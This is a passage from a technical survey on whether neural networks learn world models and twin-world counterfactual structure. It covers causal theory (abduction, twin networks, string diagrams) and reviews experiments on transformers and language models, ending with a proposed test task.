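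They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, giving it only 1% of the true forces for orbits in our solar system. This should have been easy if it had learned Newtonian mechanics, but its force predictions were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

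Their more general test, the inductive bias probe, checks what a network builds on when it learns something new. For Othello, they assigned a 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at its answers for other games. If two games lead to the same board, the answers should be the same. If they lead to different boards, the answers should usually differ. In the table, 1 is a perfect score:

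| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| First trained to predict Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Not trained beforehand | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Training on Othello did not improve the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike, and it lowered the score for telling different boards apart. In the four other types of network tested, training raised the first score and lowered the second. Networks with better scores did better at new tasks, such as working out which colour had more discs.

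These experiments measure something different from the earlier work on Othello-GPT, so the results need not conflict. Probes and edits show that a network has a record of the board and uses it to predict moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on that record when it learns another task. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks rely instead on which moves are legal. When they trained one to output the whole board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the right set of moves. The networks also treated two different boards more similarly when both allowed the same moves.

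### Why the orbit network failed

Vafa and colleagues' results don't show that transformers can't learn Newton's law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate "word", so at the start of training neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two. After training, the best linear map from these "words" back to positions had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Calculating a force requires accurate distances, so Liu and colleagues think this was enough to keep the network from learning Newton's law. They acknowledge that the network might store positions non-linearly. It must have had accurate positions in some form, since it predicted the next ones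 so well.

In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues found that the map improved with more data and got worse with more intervals. By their formula, keeping the map equally good with twice as many intervals takes about 2.2 times as much data.

They then gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now tended to build up from one prediction to the next, so they added noise to the training inputs to make the network tolerate such errors. When the network's input reached far back along the orbit, it learned a Keplerian model, fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing it. When they restricted the input to the most recent positions, they found representations of Newton's forces inside the network. Over a short enough time step, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one by Newton's law.

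The researchers therefore didn't have to write the law into the network, but they had to know that the law depends only on the recent past. In most fields nobody knows in advance which restriction is right. The researchers also simulated simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues did, using one planet and a sun whose mass never changed.

### Good prediction without the right structure

Kepler's and Newton's methods predict the same undisturbed orbit, so training a network on undisturbed orbits doesn't favor Newton's method over Kepler's. Their predictions would differ after an intervention, such as an asteroid hitting the planet and changing its speed. Kepler's method, which fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions, would be wrong from then on. Newton's, which calculates from the two latest positions, would soon be right again because the law of gravity hasn't changed. Vafa and colleagues'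 training data included no such collisions.

The orbit network is therefore not a counterexample to the theorems, because its training did not require it to handle interventions or pursue goals. It arguably has a world model by Richens and colleagues' definition, which requires only accurate probabilities for what comes next, but that model does not contain a law of gravity.

Prediction may also require less than the full state of the world. In Othello, a network that only has to name a legal move can treat two boards as the same for the moment if they allow the same moves. It will need to tell them apart later in the game, which may be why probes can still find the board in its activations, but its training doesn't reward it for making the difference easy to use for other purposes.

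Training a network on many kinds of change favors learning causal structure, but Richens and Everitt point out that the training data must also contain enough information to determine that structure. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and a network learns from records of which patients have which. The same records could have arisen if the symptom caused the disease. Unless further assumptions rule that out, no training method can guarantee good predictions of how common the disease will be after a drug suppresses the symptom, because suppressing the symptom makes the disease rarer only if the symptom causes it.

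## What a twin-world counterfactual would look like inside a network

The models that Richens and his colleagues recovered from agents can predict the effects of actions but can't answer counterfactual questions. The standard method in causal theory for answering these uses a structural causal model, and one version of this method uses two linked copies of the situation. If a neural network did the same, researchers could look for the two copies in its activations.

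### Three steps on a chain

The opening section used this chain of variables:

```
m = x + u_m
y = 2m + u_y
```

Suppose that we observe x = 1, m = 1.5 and y = 3.2, and we want to know what y would have been if x had been 2. The calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction: work out the noise from the observations. Since m is 0.5 more than x, u_m = 0.5. Since y is 0.2 more than 2m, u_y = 0.2.
2. Intervention: set x to 2, and leave the noise and the other equations alone.
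3. Prediction: run the equations again. Now m = 2.5 and y = 5.2.

A plain intervention leaves out the first step. If both noise terms are zero on average, setting x to 2 gives an average y of 4. That is the right forecast for a new case we know nothing about, but for the case we observed, the answer is 5.2. Lorenz and Tull therefore think it is misleading to paraphrase a counterfactual as a "what if" question. An experiment can show what happens if someone sets x to 2, but nobody can rerun the case in which x was 1.

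The observations don't always determine the noise. If we had seen only x and y, we would know that 2u_m + u_y = 1.2, but not how much each term contributed. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over the possible values of u_m and u_y. In this chain, we can still calculate from the total that y would have been 5.2, but we can't calculate what m would have been.

### A factual copy and a counterfactual copy

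The facts of a case usually contradict the change we want to imagine. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) uses the example of a garden where the sprinkler was on and the ground was slippery. To ask whether the ground would have been slippery with the sprinkler off, we need the sprinkler to be on as evidence and off as an intervention. The three-step method avoids this conflict by handling the evidence before the intervention, but it has to store all the information about the noise from the first step. This can be a lot, because observations link noise terms that were previously independent, as 2u_m + u_y = 1.2 does.

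In 1994, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl proposed the twin network, which keeps the evidence and the intervention apart by giving each its own copy of the variables. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, define it as follows. Every variable that has causes in the graph gets a duplicate. The duplicate's causes are the duplicates of the original causes, except that variables without causes, such as noise terms, have no duplicates and feed both copies. For the chain, this gives:

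```
  factual           shared          counterfactual

     x  <----------- u_x ----/ /---->  x' = 2
     |                                 |
     v                                 v
     m  <----------- u_m ----------->  m'
     |                                 |
     v                                 v
     y  <----------- u_y ----------->  y'
```

We enter the observations on the left, then cut the arrow into x' on the right and set x' to 2. The observations give us information about the noise, which in turn gives us information about m' and y'. A single probability calculation on this graph replaces all three steps.

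Han and colleagues give an example from electronics. A half adder has two inputs and two gates. The "sum" gate should be on when exactly one input is on, and the "carry" gate when both are. Someone turns on one input and sees that both gates are off. The counterfactual question is whether the outputs would have been correct if both inputs had been on. Each gate's condition is shared by the actual and counterfactual copies of the circuit. Suppose that a broken gate is always off. The sum gate must then be broken, but its output would still have been correct with both inputs on, because it should be off in that case. The carry gate was correctly off, but it would have been off whether or not it was broken. The outputs would therefore have been correct if, and only if, the carry gate works.

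### The same computation as a string diagram

A twin network shows which variables affect which, but not the functions. Lorenz and Tull draw the functions as well. Their diagram for the chain looks like this, with observed values in curly brackets:

```
  {y = 3.2}                             y'
      |                                 |
 [ 2m + u_y ]                    [ 2m' + u_y ]
   |      |                        |      |
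   |      +---------copy-----------+      |
   |                 |                    |
   |              (noise)                 |
   |                                      |
   +--{m = 1.5}                           |
   |                                      |
 [ x + u_m ]                      [ x' + u_m ]
   |      |                        |      |
   |      +---------copy-----------+      |
   |                 |                    |
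   |              (noise)                 |
   |                                      |
(x = 1)                               (x' = 2)
```

The curly brackets, a new symbol, end a wire and keep only the cases in which it carries the stated value. The remaining probabilities then have to be scaled up to total 100%. The lower left box can output 1.5 only if u_m is 0.5, and the upper left box can output 3.2 only if u_y is 0.2. The copies take these values to the right-hand side, where the boxes compute 2.5 and 5.2. This single diagram therefore contains abduction, intervention and prediction.

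The diagram also shows why a counterfactual needs evidence. If we replace the observations on the left with discards, the left-hand boxes disappear by the rule from the opening section. Only the plain intervention on the right remains, in which y' is 4 on average.

A counterfactual can involve more than two copies. Lorenz and Tull discuss a medical example by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl that uses three. A doctor wants to know how likely a patient would be to have a symptom at a certain dose of one drug. She knows which doses of this drug and a second one the patient actually took, and how an intermediate symptom responds when someone sets the dose of the second drug. The actual doses, the imagined dose and the response to the second drug each belong to a different copy.

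### Which parts merge, and what the rest costs

A twin network often needs fewer duplicates than its definition includes. If two boxes contain the same function and receive the same inputs, their outputs must be equal, so a single box whose output is copied can replace them. Lorenz and Tull give a procedure that merges such boxes from the bottom of the diagram up. In the chain, m and m' can't merge because x and x' differ. But if we ask what y would have been had m been 3, x is unchanged, so x and x' merge and only m and y need two values. In that case, y would have been 2 × 3 + 0.2 = 6.2. In the garden, turning off the sprinkler can't change the season or the rain, so only the sprinkler, the wetness and the slipperiness need two values. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), which applies twin networks to medical diagnosis, reports that such merging can greatly simplify the graph.

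Han and colleagues calculated a limit on how much computation the remaining duplicates can add. Many algorithms for causal graphs take time that grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how many variables the algorithm has to consider together. If the original graph has treewidth w, the twin network's is at most 2w + 1. For example, an algorithm that needs a table covering 11 yes-or-no variables, with 2,048 entries, may need one covering 22, with about 4.2 million, the square of the original size. Counterfactual questions are therefore feasible whenever ordinary ones are, provided someone has specified the whole causal model. In tests on random causal models, the average increase in treewidth could be smaller than this limit allows.

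These computational demands come from considering many possible values of the noise. When we know the noise, as in the chain, we only need to rerun some of the equations for the second copy. A neural network that worked this way would mainly need room to store two values of the same variable separately.

Some methods avoid the second copy. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, propose one for ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities. They object that a twin network doubles the size of a program and relies on untestable assumptions about how variables in different worlds are related. Their method splits only the variable being changed. One half keeps the variable's causes, and the other takes the imposed value and passes it to the variable's effects. In their experiments, this reduced the time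 needed to compute answers by about 35%.

Habib and colleagues prove that their method gives the right counterfactual probabilities under certain conditions. In the chain, however, splitting x leaves only one y, which follows from x = 2, so it isn't clear where to enter the observation that y was 3.2. The method seems best suited to evidence about things the intervention doesn't affect.

### Why experiments may not settle the answer

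All these methods require the functions, and experiments may not be enough to determine them. A fair coin gives a simpler example of this than the two models in the opening section. Suppose that X, Y and U are each 0 or 1, and that a fair coin toss determines U. In the first model, Y = U. In the second, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In both models, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever value an experimenter gives X. But suppose that X was 0 and Y was 1. Then U was 1 in both models. Had X been 1, Y would still have been 1 in the first model but 0 in the second.

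Experiments can still narrow down the answer. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, use the example of Ann and Bob, who are often invited to the same parties. When Ann goes, Bob goes 90% of the time. When she stays away, he stays away 90% of the time. Tonight neither of them came. Would Bob have come if Ann had? There are only four ways in which Bob's behaviour on a given evening can depend on Ann's. In the table, the last two columns show how common each might be:

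| Bob's behaviour that evening | If his two kinds of exception are unrelated | If his only exceptions come from anger at Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away whatever Ann does | 9% | 0% |
| Does the same as Ann | 81% | 90% |
| Does the opposite of Ann | 1% | 10% |
| Comes whatever Ann does | 9% | 0% |

Both columns fit Bob's record. Since both people stayed away tonight, only the first two rows are possible. In the first column, the probability that Bob would have come is 81 out of 90, or 90%. In the second, it is 100%, because his absence proves that he wasn't angry.

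Balke and Pearl find limits for such answers by searching through every set of shares that fits the data. Here the answer must lie between about 89% and 100%, and it is lowest if Bob never does the opposite of Ann. With the fair coin, the same calculation allows any answer from 0% to 100%.

Experiments can settle some counterfactuals. Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm determines whether they could settle a given one when the causal graph is known. Lorenz and Tull show, by redrawing the diagram, that experiments could settle the counterfactual in their medical example with three copies.

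If a neural network is trained only on records and experiments, those data may fit several answers to a counterfactual question equally well. A network that still gives a definite answer must be relying on a further assumption, such as that noise always adds to an effect and never reverses it. Researchers can mark its answers right or wrong only in a situation whose functions they know, such as the chain.

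### Abstraction for counterfactual questions

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull extend causal abstraction from interventions to counterfactual queries, building on a definition that others had proposed for specific values. A counterfactual query runs several copies of a model with the same noise, sets some variables in each copy, and reads off others. The result is the joint distribution of the variables read off. We get an actual counterfactual by fixing some of their values as evidence.

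Each variable of the simple model, apart from the noise, has its own group of variables in the detailed model and a function that translates their values. The simple model is a counterfactual abstraction of the detailed one if the following holds for every counterfactual query:

```
translate( results of all the detailed copies )  =  results of all the simple copies,

given the translated settings
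```

The noise terms of the two models don't have to correspond. Only their effects on the other variables matter.

The two coin models show why the copies have to be compared jointly. When one copy runs with X = 0 and the other with X = 1, the two values of Y are always the same in the first model and always different in the second. If we translate each value as itself, the models match under each intervention taken alone, but neither is a counterfactual abstraction of the other.

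For an ordinary neural network, the stronger requirement of counterfactual abstraction often adds nothing. Such a network has no noise of its own, so the input and any intervention determine the result of each run. If the network and a simple model match on every input and under every intervention, they also match when we compare several runs on the same input. Counterfactual abstraction is therefore weak evidence about whether the network represents alternatives to what happened in the world.

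Researchers can use the twin network itself as the simple model. They give the neural network a description of a case and a counterfactual question about it, then test whether the twin network's variables, including m' and the noise, correspond to parts of the neural network's activations during a single run.

### Deriving the signs of a twin structure

What follows is a derivation from the definition of a twin network and not a finding about any neural network. Suppose that a network receives the equations of the chain, the observations x = 1, m = 1.5 and y = 3.2, and the question of what y would have been if x had been 2. It answers 5.2. If it contains a twin structure, we should expect three things:

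1. It represents the factual and counterfactual values separately, so that m = 1.5 and m' = 2.5 are both present.
2. It has one representation of each noise term, and changing it moves both copies.
3. Changing a value in one copy affects later values in that copy and leaves the other copy alone.

The table shows what each change should do:

| What the experimenter overwrites | Factual m and y | Counterfactual m' and y' |
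|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 and 3.2 | 2.5 and 5.2 |
| The noise u_m, from 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.8 and 3.8 | 2.8 and 5.8 |
| The factual m, from 1.5 to 2 | 2 and 4.2 | 2.5 and 5.2 |
| The counterfactual m', from 2.5 to 3 | 1.5 and 3.2 | 3 and 6.2 |

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. The network will almost certainly contain 1.5 and 3.2, because they are in the question, and 5.2, because it is the answer. The value of m', 2.5, is more informative because it is in neither. But a probe that finds 2.5 shows only that the information is there. If the network also uses it, overwriting it with 3 should change the answer to 6.2.

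The second row assumes that the network computes the factual y from the noise, as the graph does. But a network given y = 3.2 as input doesn't need to compute it. It may infer the noise and use it only to compute the counterfactual values, which would be the three-step method with a single copy. Changing the noise would then change m' and y' but not m and y.

To tell these apart, the experimenter has to leave some of the facts for the network to work out. For example, the prompt could give x = 1, u_m = 0.5 and u_y = 0.2, and ask both what y is and what it would have been if x had been 2. If the network uses one representation of the noise for both answers, changing u_m to 0.8 in that representation should change the first answer from 3.2 to 3.8 and the second from 5.2 to 5.8. If it has a separate representation for each answer, changing one would change only the corresponding answer.

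The third row applies only to changes made after the network has inferred the noise terms. Overwriting the factual m before then amounts to giving the network different evidence. With m = 1.8 and the same x and y, the noise terms become 0.8 and −0.4, and m' becomes 2.8. An early change that spreads to the counterfactual copy is therefore not evidence against a twin structure.

We also shouldn't expect a network to have two copies of everything. If the question is about a different m, the network could represent x once and use it for both versions, just as the two boxes merge in the string diagram.

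### A shortcut with no second world

A network can also get the right answer in a much simpler way:

```
y' = y + 2(x' − x) = 3.2 + 2(2 − 1) = 5.2
```

This formula is correct for every case in the chain. The noise adds the same amount to y and y' and cancels in their difference, so the network can get the right answer without m, m' or the noise. If it works this way, the experimenter will find no 2.5 to overwrite and no noise term that changes the answer. Perfect accuracy on this chain is therefore not evidence of a twin structure.

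A different chain would expose this particular shortcut. Suppose that the noise multiplies x instead of adding to it:

```
m = x × u_m
y = 2m + u_y
```

With the same observations, u_m is 1.5 and u_y is still 0.2. If x had been 2, m would have been 3 and y 6.2. The old shortcut is now wrong, because it still gives 5.2. But a new one, y' = y + 2m(x'/x − 1), gives 6.2, again without a second copy.

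Such a formula always exists, because the right answer depends only on the equations, the evidence and the imagined change, all of which the network has been given. Researchers who look only at answers therefore can't prove that a network has a twin structure, though they can make shortcuts less plausible. A chain of 10 variables has 45 pairs in which one variable affects another, so a network that learned a separate formula for each pair would need 45 formulas, while nine mechanisms could answer every question. If a network trained on some of the pairs also gets the others right, it is probably reusing the mechanisms.

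Even this wouldn't show that the network keeps two copies. It could be using the three-step method. In a chain where the noise is only added, it could also be multiplying the coefficients between two variables without representing the noise. Only experiments on the network's activations can distinguish these possibilities.

### Two other meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers also use "counterfactual" for two things that don't require a network to represent two worlds. One is the counterfactual explanation, which the opening section illustrated with a bank loan. As Tull and colleagues describe it, someone picks a different output and searches for the smallest change to the input that produces it. This search works back from the output to the input, whereas a causal counterfactual changes a cause and works forward to its effects, keeping the noise the same.

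The two can give different answers for the chain. Suppose a model predicts y from x alone. If the noise is zero on average, its best prediction is 2x. For x = 1, it predicts 2, and the smallest change that raises its prediction to 5 is to set x to 2.5. In the case we observed, however, y was already 3.2, so an x of 1.9 would have been enough for y to reach 5. The figure of 2.5 is correct for the model's predictions, but it doesn't account for what we learned about the noise in this case.

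The other meaning comes from experiments on neural networks. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treats the normal and corrupted runs in the circuit tests described earlier as two worlds. Interchange interventions also combine activity from separate runs. In Lorenz and Tull's diagrams of interchange interventions, each copy of the model has its own input, whereas the copies in a twin network share their noise and differ in the interventions applied to them.

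The experimenter, rather than the network, keeps the two runs and compares them. An experimenter could also record a thermostat's signals in a cold room and a warm one and swap them, even though a thermostat has no representation of how warm the room might have been.

Changing one activation while keeping the input the same produces a causal counterfactual, because everything else that the output depends on stays as it was. But the counterfactual is about the network's computation. It shows what the network would have answered with a different activation, and the network could reach that answer through the shortcut, the three-step method or a twin structure.

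## The evidence on twin-world structure in trained models

Researchers have mostly studied counterfactual reasoning in trained models by checking the models' answers, which can't distinguish a twin structure from a shortcut. A few have examined or changed activations, but usually to answer a different question. In the experiment closest to the chain in the previous section, researchers trained small networks to reuse the noise of one particular case.

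### Reusing the noise of one case

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave their networks lists of number pairs that follow the equation y = βx + u. The slope β is the same throughout a list but differs between lists, and each pair has its own noise u. The network sees neither β nor u. At the end of the list, the prompt points to one of the pairs and gives a new x, and the network has to output what y would have been in that case. In this invented list, β is 2:

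```
pair 1:    x = 1,  y = 2.5
pair 2:    x = 3,  y = 5.7
pair 3:    x = 2,  y = 4.1
question:  pair 2, if x had been 5
```

The noise in pair 2 is 5.7 − 6 = −0.3, so the answer is 10 − 0.3 = 9.7. The network has to estimate β from the whole list but take the noise from pair 2 alone. If it used the average noise in the list, 0.1, it would output 10.1.

Miller and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch, along with three kinds of recurrent network, which read their input one item at a time. The lists had up to 50 pairs. All four networks learned the task. The transformer had the lowest error and needed the fewest pairs, though two of the recurrent networks did about as well on longer lists.

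A large fall in error doesn't by itself show that a network infers the noise of the particular case. In the training data, the right answers have a variance of 169, but u varies around its average in each list with a variance of 1. A predictor that was given β and the average noise but ignored the chosen pair would therefore have a mean squared error of 1. Miller and colleagues describe the transformer's error on long lists as near optimal. An optimal predictor does use the chosen pair's noise, but the difference between the two predictors' errors is small compared with 169.

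They also tried three other equations, with 35 pairs in each list. In the table, the last column gives the error of the same hypothetical predictor, calculated from the distributions that generated the data:

| How y depends on βx and u | Variance of the right answers | Transformer's error | Error when ignoring the chosen pair's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their sum, passed through a tanh curve | 0.3144 | 0.0058 | at most 0.0059 |
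| Their sum, passed through a sigmoid curve | 0.0355 | 0.0005 | at most 0.0004 |
| Their product | 0.7888 | 0.0437 | about 0.046 |

The transformer's errors are 18 to 71 times smaller than the variance, but not clearly smaller than those of a predictor that ignores the chosen pair. The transformer may still have used the noise, because it also had to estimate β, which adds error, but these three results don't establish that it did.

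### Which parts of the transformer mattered

Miller and colleagues trained transformers without some of their parts to find out which parts the task requires. Attention-only transformers learned the task, with somewhat higher error. A transformer without attention did no better than always giving the average answer. The same would happen on any task that depends on the list, because without attention the network can't combine the new x with anything earlier in the list.

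The error also fell as the team spread eight attention heads over more layers, from one to two, four and eight. With a single layer, the transformer did no better with 50 pairs than with one, so it apparently couldn't estimate the slope from the list. The networks also needed training data from about ten or more settings of the hidden quantity that determines the typical slope and noise.

These experiments suggest that the transformer works in several steps and copies numbers from the list, but a twin structure and a shortcut would both require that. Miller and colleagues prove that a shortcut exists whenever x and y determine the noise. In the example, the network can calculate 5.7 + 2 × (5 − 3) = 9.7 without representing the noise. For the product equation, it doesn't need the slope either, because the new y is the old y multiplied by the ratio of the new x to the old x.

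The team did not search the activations for u or test the effect of changing it. The task also has no variable between x and y, so there is no counterfactual intermediate value to look for. The study is therefore good evidence about behaviour and which components the task needs, but it does not show whether the model uses a twin structure or a shortcut.

A second task is closer to telling an alternative story. The network reads the history of a predator population and its prey, with random disturbances at each of about 20 moments. It then receives different starting numbers and has to continue the alternative history with the same disturbances. Every intermediate value now has two versions, but the network writes out the second version one number at a time and can reread it. Each run only has to produce the next number, so the network needn't hold both histories in its activations. The disturbances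 also cancel when one history is subtracted from the other, as in the simpler task.

Miller and colleagues examined the attention patterns in this second task. In an eight-layer, attention-only transformer, one head copied information forward by one position, and five later heads gave most weight to recent numbers. The patterns show where information moves, but not whether that information includes the disturbances.

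### Two copies by design

Researchers can also build the two copies into a network. In *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021) gave a network two outputs, one for what happened and one for what would have happened under a different treatment. The network computes both outputs from the same noise input and the same background information about the case, such as a mother's health.

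Training the second output is difficult because nobody observes what would have happened under the other treatment, so Vlontzos and colleagues trained it on the average outcome expected for similar cases under that treatment. To answer a question about a particular case, a program outside the network does the abduction. It runs the trained network with many random noise values and keeps the runs whose first output matches what happened. If 200 of 1,000 runs match, and the second output is "survived" in 150 of those, the answer is a 75% chance of survival.

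Many sets of mechanisms fit the same data, so Vlontzos and colleagues put the treatments and outcomes in order and assumed that a higher treatment never leads to a lower outcome for anyone. They tested this on German credit records by estimating the chance that people with a bad credit rating would have had a good one if their account status had been different. For the largest change in status, the network with the assumption gave a 40% chance after an improvement and 14% after a deterioration. Without the assumption, the figures were 3% and 7%, with wide margins of error.

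The team also made up outcomes for the credit records so that they would know the right counterfactual answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the assumption raised the score for these answers from 0.47 to 0.98. Such a gain depends on the assumption being right, which nobody can check in most real data.

Another test used data on pairs of human twins. Vlontzos and colleagues treated the lighter and heavier twin as the same baby with two different birth weights, and predicted whether one would survive its first year from what happened to the other. Their method scored 86%, where guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking of the risks scores 100%. An earlier method that didn't use the other twin's outcome scored 83%. This illustrates why evidence about a case helps, though the methods also differ in other ways, and human twins are only approximate counterfactuals of each other.

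This work shows that a network can have a twin structure if people design it that way, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Even the shared noise input may not work as intended. The published training algorithm draws the noise at random, independently of each case's outcome, and a network trained only to minimise squared error has the lowest error when its output doesn't depend on such an input. The accurate answers suggest that the noise had some effect in practice, but they are evidence about the network's outputs, not about what its trained parts represent.

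### Asking language models for each step

Language models are not built with such wiring, and most studies of them test behaviour. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a counterfactual question into four tasks: identifying the variables, drawing the causal graph, finding which variable the question changes, and working out the new outcome. The team collected 11 datasets, including everyday "what if" questions, images, arithmetic and computer code.

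Their example is a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied 5 hours a week and scored 78 on an exam. With tutoring, the student would have studied 9 hours a week and scored 85. Study hours are a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome.

On everyday questions, GPT-5 scored 92 out of 100 for identifying the cause, 87 for the mediator and 92 for the outcome. On questions about what a piece of code would do, it scored 69, 63 and 67. Mediators were the hardest to identify in both cases. They are also the variables that would need two values in a twin structure, but the fact that a model can name a mediator when asked doesn't show that it computes one when answering directly.

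Yang and colleagues' formula for the answer has no noise term. The student's predicted score with tutoring depends only on the tutoring and the family's income, so a student with the same income who had scored 60 would also get 85. The calculation is therefore an intervention, not a counterfactual. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the same objection to simulators presented as replaying an episode with one decision changed. It calls the result "only conditional generation with causal language attached" if the simulator doesn't infer the background factors of that episode.

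Some of the datasets use "counterfactual" even more loosely. One switches arithmetic from base 10 to base 9, so that 15 + 17 equals 33 instead of 32. A model that answers correctly can apply an unfamiliar rule, but the task has no earlier event for it to compare with an alternative.

### Recalling a fact or copying a falsehood

Some research on conflicting information does look inside language models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeats a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues. Each prompt contains a false statement and then an unfinished copy of it, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can complete the second sentence with the fact, "Apple", or copy the false word, "Google".

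The researchers translated the activations at each layer into scores for the two words and found signals for both, in different places. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the early signal for the false word was strongest where the prompt mentions it, while the early signal for the true word was strongest around the phrase "was developed by". Both signals then grew at the end of the prompt, mainly through attention.

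In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads largely determined whether the model answered with the true word or the false one. When Dotsinski and colleagues made two of these heads attend five times as strongly to the false word, the share of true answers rose from 5% to 46%. The heads suppressed copying of the false word and didn't directly promote the true one.

The experiment gives internal evidence only of two possible answers to one question. A twin structure would also need a connected version of the situation behind each answer, whereas a model could copy the word "Google" without any such connections. If "Google" were part of a connected version, a model asked where the iPhone's developer has its headquarters should answer "Mountain View" in the imagined case and "Cupertino" in the real one. Changing the developer in the imagined case should then change only the answer for that case.

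The reproduction also found limits to the original result. Asking "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 small to about 50% without changing the heads. Many of the original prompts were about products whose names include the maker, such as "Honda Aviator", and the two heads mattered much less for other subjects. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The heads' role therefore seems to depend on the model, the wording and the topic, which would be odd for a general mechanism for imagining alternatives.

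### Rerunning a model with the same luck

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so one can ask what it would have written after an edit if the random draws had been the same. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) describe the random choice as adding a separate random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the model's score for each possible next word, then choosing the word with the highest total. This procedure selects each word with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it.

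With two possible words and invented numbers, an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome could work like this:

| Word | Noise | Original score and total | Edited score and total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.2 | 2.0 → 2.2 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| Rome | 0.7 | 1.0 → 1.7 | 2.5 → 3.2 |

Ravfogel and colleagues' method estimates what an edited model would have written with the same random noise as the original, such as "Rome" where the original wrote "Paris". The exact noise values can't be recovered from the original sentence, but each word in it must have had the highest sum of score and noise at its position. The method samples noise values that meet this condition and runs the edited model with them. Because the noise is reused, any difference between the two sentences is an effect of the edit. If the edit doesn't change the scores for an unrelated sentence, the edited model writes the same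 sentence again.

The team tested this on 500 sentences with openings from Wikipedia that had little to do with the edits. Edits to the location of the Louvre and the habitat of koalas still changed about 10–15% of the text, and the other methods changed more. In a separate test on 75 sentences about the Louvre, 55% of the rewritten sentences placed it in Rome, while the rest still mentioned Paris. Some rewrites changed more than the city. For example, a museum founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

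Ravfogel and colleagues point out that other ways of making the random choice would give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds the objection that attaching noise to individual words ignores their meaning. If a model wrote "purchase", the noise raises the probability of that word but not of "buy". The paper proposes instead inferring the noise in a more abstract description of what the model did, working out the counterfactual description, and only then choosing words to fit it.

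Both methods have the form of a twin network, in which two versions of the model share the same noise. However, the researchers run the two versions, and the noise is the randomness in choosing words. The result shows what the model would have written about the Louvre, but it is not evidence that the model represents a world in which the museum had been built elsewhere.

### Signs of alternatives inside one run

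Four searches of the preprint server arXiv returned no paper from 2025 or 2026 that claims to have found linked factual and counterfactual copies in a single run of a trained network. The searches didn't cover blogs or news sites, so such a claim could exist elsewhere. Several studies report results similar enough to be mistaken for this claim.

*Before the Choice* (2026) discusses whether a language model's activations contain options that it doesn't choose. It cites a study by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found information about correct continuations that the model didn't use in several tasks. The network may store how the options relate to each other, it may have computed the consequences of each option during the run, or the researchers' decoder may have learned to reconstruct the options. Even computing the consequences wouldn't amount to a twin structure, because a network can list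 possible next moves without inferring the background conditions of something that has already happened.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a language-model feature that activates on "would have" and similar wording. When the researchers strengthened it, the model wrote in hypotheticals, even about photosynthesis. The evidence ties the feature to a way of writing, though a researcher could easily label it "counterfactual".

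*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) swapped activations between two versions of a prompt. The swaps accounted for up to 19% of the difference between the model's outputs, at least twice the effect of swapping the same number of random positions. However, each version was run separately. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) does use a twin network to study false memories in AI agents, but as a tool for proving a theorem about how agents update their beliefs.

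### A task that needs both worlds

A decisive experiment would need a task that a network can't solve with a general formula, and edits whose effects differ depending on how the network works. Here is a proposal with invented numbers. Every prompt contains two new random tables. The first shows how x and a hidden condition u determine the colour of a lamp and a letter m:

| | u = 1 | u = 2 | u = 3 |
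|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | red, m = B | green, m = D | blue, m = A |
| x = 2 | green, m = C | blue, m = E | red, m = F |

The second table turns the letter into a number y:

| m | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The prompt then states that x was 1 and the lamp was green, and asks how much larger y would have been if x had been 2. The network has to answer with a number without writing out its reasoning first.

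A green lamp with x = 1 means that u was 2, so m was D and y was 6. If x had been 2, m would have been E and y would have been 8, so the answer is 8 − 6 = 2. A network that wrongly held the lamp's color fixed instead of u would get m = C and answer −4. The task therefore tests whether the network carries over the hidden condition u or just the observed color of the lamp.

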